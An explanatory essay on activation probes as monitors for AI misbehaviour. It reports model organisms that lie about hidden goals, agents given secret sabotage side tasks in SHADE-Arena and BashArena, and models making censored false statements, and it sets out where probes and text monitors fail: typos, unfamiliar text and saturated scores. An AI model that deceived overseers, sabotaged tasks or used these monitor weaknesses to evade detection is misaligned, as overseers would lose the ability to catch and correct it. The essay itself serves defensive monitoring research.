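Suppose a chemical leaks into the water in the tank without changing its volume or density. The flow meters, level sensor and pressure gauge read the same as they would without the leak. If readings have the same distribution with and without a fault, any threshold flags faulty and healthy cases equally often, so recall equals the false-alarm rate and the AUROC is 0.5. Engineers call such a fault undetectable from those measurements. Detecting it requires another measurement, here perhaps from a conductivity sensor. The three Tennessee Eastman faults that most studies leave out are close to undetectable in this sense.

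For a language model, another measurement could mean a different layer, more tokens, or the model's answer to an added question. A probe's failure does not prove that a fault is undetectable, because the problem may be the examples or the probe's design. For instance, some of the failures that MOOD's classifier missed might show up in the activations of the model that wrote the answers.

*Telling FIBS* includes a case in which a lie cannot be detected from text alone. The researchers used model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have an unwanted behavior. Two of them denied having the same hidden goal, but one did have it and was lying. With the reasoning removed, the two transcripts had the same structure, and the text gave no sign of which denial was the lie. A probe on the activations distinguished the lie from the true denial with an AUROC of 0.995.

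Reading the model's activations did not always help. One organism recommended a fictional cloud provider to business customers and denied doing so, but behaved normally towards users of the free version. With business customers, the probe caught 94% of the false denials at a false-alarm rate of 2%. When the same model denied the goal to free users, the probe flagged only 2% of the denials, no more than its false-alarm rate. The researchers suggest that the model may not "believe" it has the goal when talking to free users, in which case its denials would not be lies.

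For another organism, which had a hidden goal related to mathematics, the AUROC was only 0.63. It rose to 0.93 when the conversation contained an example of the hidden behavior. Changing the threshold could not have raised the AUROC. A developer can also use the model's outputs, for example by comparing the probabilities it gives to "Yes" and "No" when asked whether it answered truthfully. Across the eight organisms, this simple measure had a median AUROC of 0.91, about the same as the probe's.

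### How typing errors affect a probe

Test conversations are usually tidy, but people make typing errors. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) tested a linear probe that reads the last token of the user's message in Llama-3.1-8B to separate malicious from harmless prompts. They used 168,440 prompts from 29 public collections. They trained the probe on clean text, then added an average of 3.3 small errors to each test message, mostly near the end, such as replacing a letter with its neighbour on the keyboard or a question mark with a full stop.

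At a false-alarm rate of 1%, recall fell from 97.4% to 85.4%, while the AUROC fell only from 0.998 to 0.993. A larger classifier at the same token did no better, losing 12.5 points of recall.

The position of the probe explains the loss. A wrong letter turned the activations at its own token by 43 to 56 degrees, but the effect fell below 15% of that within about ten tokens. Later tokens combine information from the whole message, and one misspelled word is only a small part of it. Reading a little further on therefore avoids most of the disturbance. The researchers had their software add about 30 fixed tokens after the message, read the probe at the end of them, and then discard them before the model wrote its answer. They compared this with training the probe on text that contained errors:

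| Linear probe | Recall, clean text | Recall, with errors |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.4% | 85.4% |
| Trained on text with errors | 97.5% | 93.8% |
| Reads after the added tokens | 99.3% | 98.7% |

Probes that combined all the tokens in the message lost at most half a point. However, when every second word had an error, a probe that averaged the tokens lost 17 points, while probes that could give some tokens more weight lost about 4.

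Unfamiliar text hurt the probes more than spelling errors did. When David and colleagues tested probes on collections left out of the training data, the AUROC was between 0.81 and 0.92 even before they added any errors. The linear probe's recall at 1% false alarms was only 39% on the seven collections where this could be measured, and 47% with the added tokens. A proof test built from the same sources as the training data would therefore greatly overstate how well the probes work.

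### Probes for sabotage by AI agents

*Telling FIBS*, published in October 2026, planted a more serious fault. It gave AI agents an ordinary task and, in some runs, secret instructions to also complete a harmful or unrequested side task. It ran nine models on 14 scenarios from a test called SHADE-Arena, with 700 runs per agent. It ran the three largest on 628 tasks from a second test, BashArena, with 3,140 runs per agent.

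The probes were trained on about 153,000 transcripts, half of which contained a statement that the speaker should have known was false. Few of the transcripts resembled sabotage. To use the probes on an agent, the software added a question after each step, such as "Did you take actions towards a hidden side task?" It filled in "No" and then "Yes" as the answer and took the difference between the two probe scores. This difference is meant to indicate whether a denial would be a lie.

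The table gives recall on BashArena at a false-alarm rate of 1%. The probe combines activations from six layers and many tokens. The first two monitors read the agent's actions as text, without its private reasoning:

| Agent | Claude Haiku 5.5 | The agent's own model | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 35% | 42% | 73% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 51% | no alarms | 66% |
| Kimi K3 | 48% | 76% | 92% |

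On Qwen, Claude Haiku 5.5 and the probe had almost equal AUROCs (0.976 and 0.980), but the probe caught twice as many sabotage steps. This is partly due to the scoring. Text monitors gave scores from 0 to 100, and Nemotron gave the maximum to just over 1% of harmless steps, so no threshold could keep its false alarms within the limit. Claude Haiku 5.5's refusals also counted as maximum suspicion. Finer scores and fewer refusals might narrow the gap.

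The probe's advantage was less consistent on SHADE-Arena. The best probe and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol each caught about 65% of Kimi K3's sabotage steps. The best probe design also varied by model. On Nemotron-3 Ultra, a linear probe caught 46% of sabotage steps, compared with 29% for the design in the table, but on Kimi K3 it caught only 16%. A developer would have to repeat the test on their own model before choosing a detector.

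The researchers set the thresholds on the same steps they used for the test, so the 1% false alarm rate might not hold on new data. The rate is also per step. A BashArena run with Qwen averages about 66 steps, and if errors were independent, roughly half of honest runs of that length would raise at least one false alarm. But a monitor needs to catch only one step to expose a run, so recall per run would probably be higher than the recall in the table.

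### Do planted behaviors resemble natural ones?

Researchers plant behaviors in models so that they know what a detector should find. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) notes that the truth is often unknown for natural misbehavior. But an agent that follows secret instructions may differ internally from one that decides on sabotage by itself. The sabotage study partly guards against probes that merely detect the instructions. Its harmless examples included steps that the same instructed agents took before they began the sabotage, so a probe that flagged those steps would have had a higher false-alarm rate.

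Training a behavior into a model can also damage it. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) examined 80 small models that other researchers had trained to follow a hidden rule, such as one for when to buy a car. The models' conversation scores were 86% of the original model's, and they scored only 47% on a measure of how natural their reasoning looked. Retraining them on pairs of better and worse answers recovered much of the loss.

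This affected how well tools for reading activations worked, including the logit lens, which translates activations into the words they make most likely. The logit lens tended to improve most at revealing the hidden rule in the models whose general abilities had recovered most. A damaged test model can therefore make a tool look worse than it is. Some training methods instead make detection too easy, because they leave traces of the planted behavior in the activations even on unrelated text. Wang and colleagues did not test probes of the kind described here, but probes read the same activations and could be affected in both ways.

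They recommend blending the trained model with the original:

new weights = (1 − q) × original weights + q × trained weights

A lower q keeps the model closer to normal but weakens the planted behavior, so the developer has to check that enough of it remains.

Political censorship provides the best evidence in these studies on behavior that researchers did not train into the models for the test. *Telling FIBS* used 90 sensitive questions on which models developed in China are known to make false statements. Every probe design reached an AUROC of at least 0.98 on all but the smallest of the six models. However, the test kept only answers that a judge rated clearly false or clearly true, and false political statements may have little in common with sabotage.

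### A test schedule for a bank of probes

No study has tested a maintenance schedule for probes. The one below is an inference from plant practice, for a bank of 60:

| When | Test | Failures it could find |
|---|---|---|
| Continuously | Compare each probe's number of alarms with its usual range | Disconnected probes, large shifts in scores |
| Every day | Send 10 known bad conversations per behavior, and some harmless ones, through the live system | Dead probes, wrongly matched activations, lost alarms |
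| Every month | Run 100 bad cases per behavior and at least 300 harmless ones, including typing errors and long agent sessions | Lower recall, thresholds that no longer fit |
| Before any change to the model or its software goes live | Repeat the monthly test | Damage from the change |
| Every year | Have people write new cases and read a sample of conversations that raised no alarm | Kinds of misbehavior missing from the other tests |

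The daily test uses 600 bad conversations. Software should check the results, because reviewers who handle 12 alarms an hour would need up to 50 hours. The developer should also keep the test cases out of the probes' training data, and mark them in a way that the alarm software can read but the model cannot. A healthy probe fails the monthly test about 2% of the time, so about one of the 60 probes will fail by chance each month. Repeating the test with new cases would identify most of these chance failures.

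Cutting the yearly test could be a mistake, even though it takes the most human work. Suppose each probe has 0.2 hidden failures a year, of which the daily test can find 50%, the monthly test another 40%, and only the yearly test the last 10%. The average probability of failure on demand is then about 0.013, and the failures that only the yearly test can find account for three quarters of it.

These percentages and the failure rate are guesses. A developer could replace them with real figures by recording every failure and which test found it. At 0.2 failures per probe per year, 60 probes would produce about 12 failures in the first year, enough for a rough estimate unless most of them came from the same software update.
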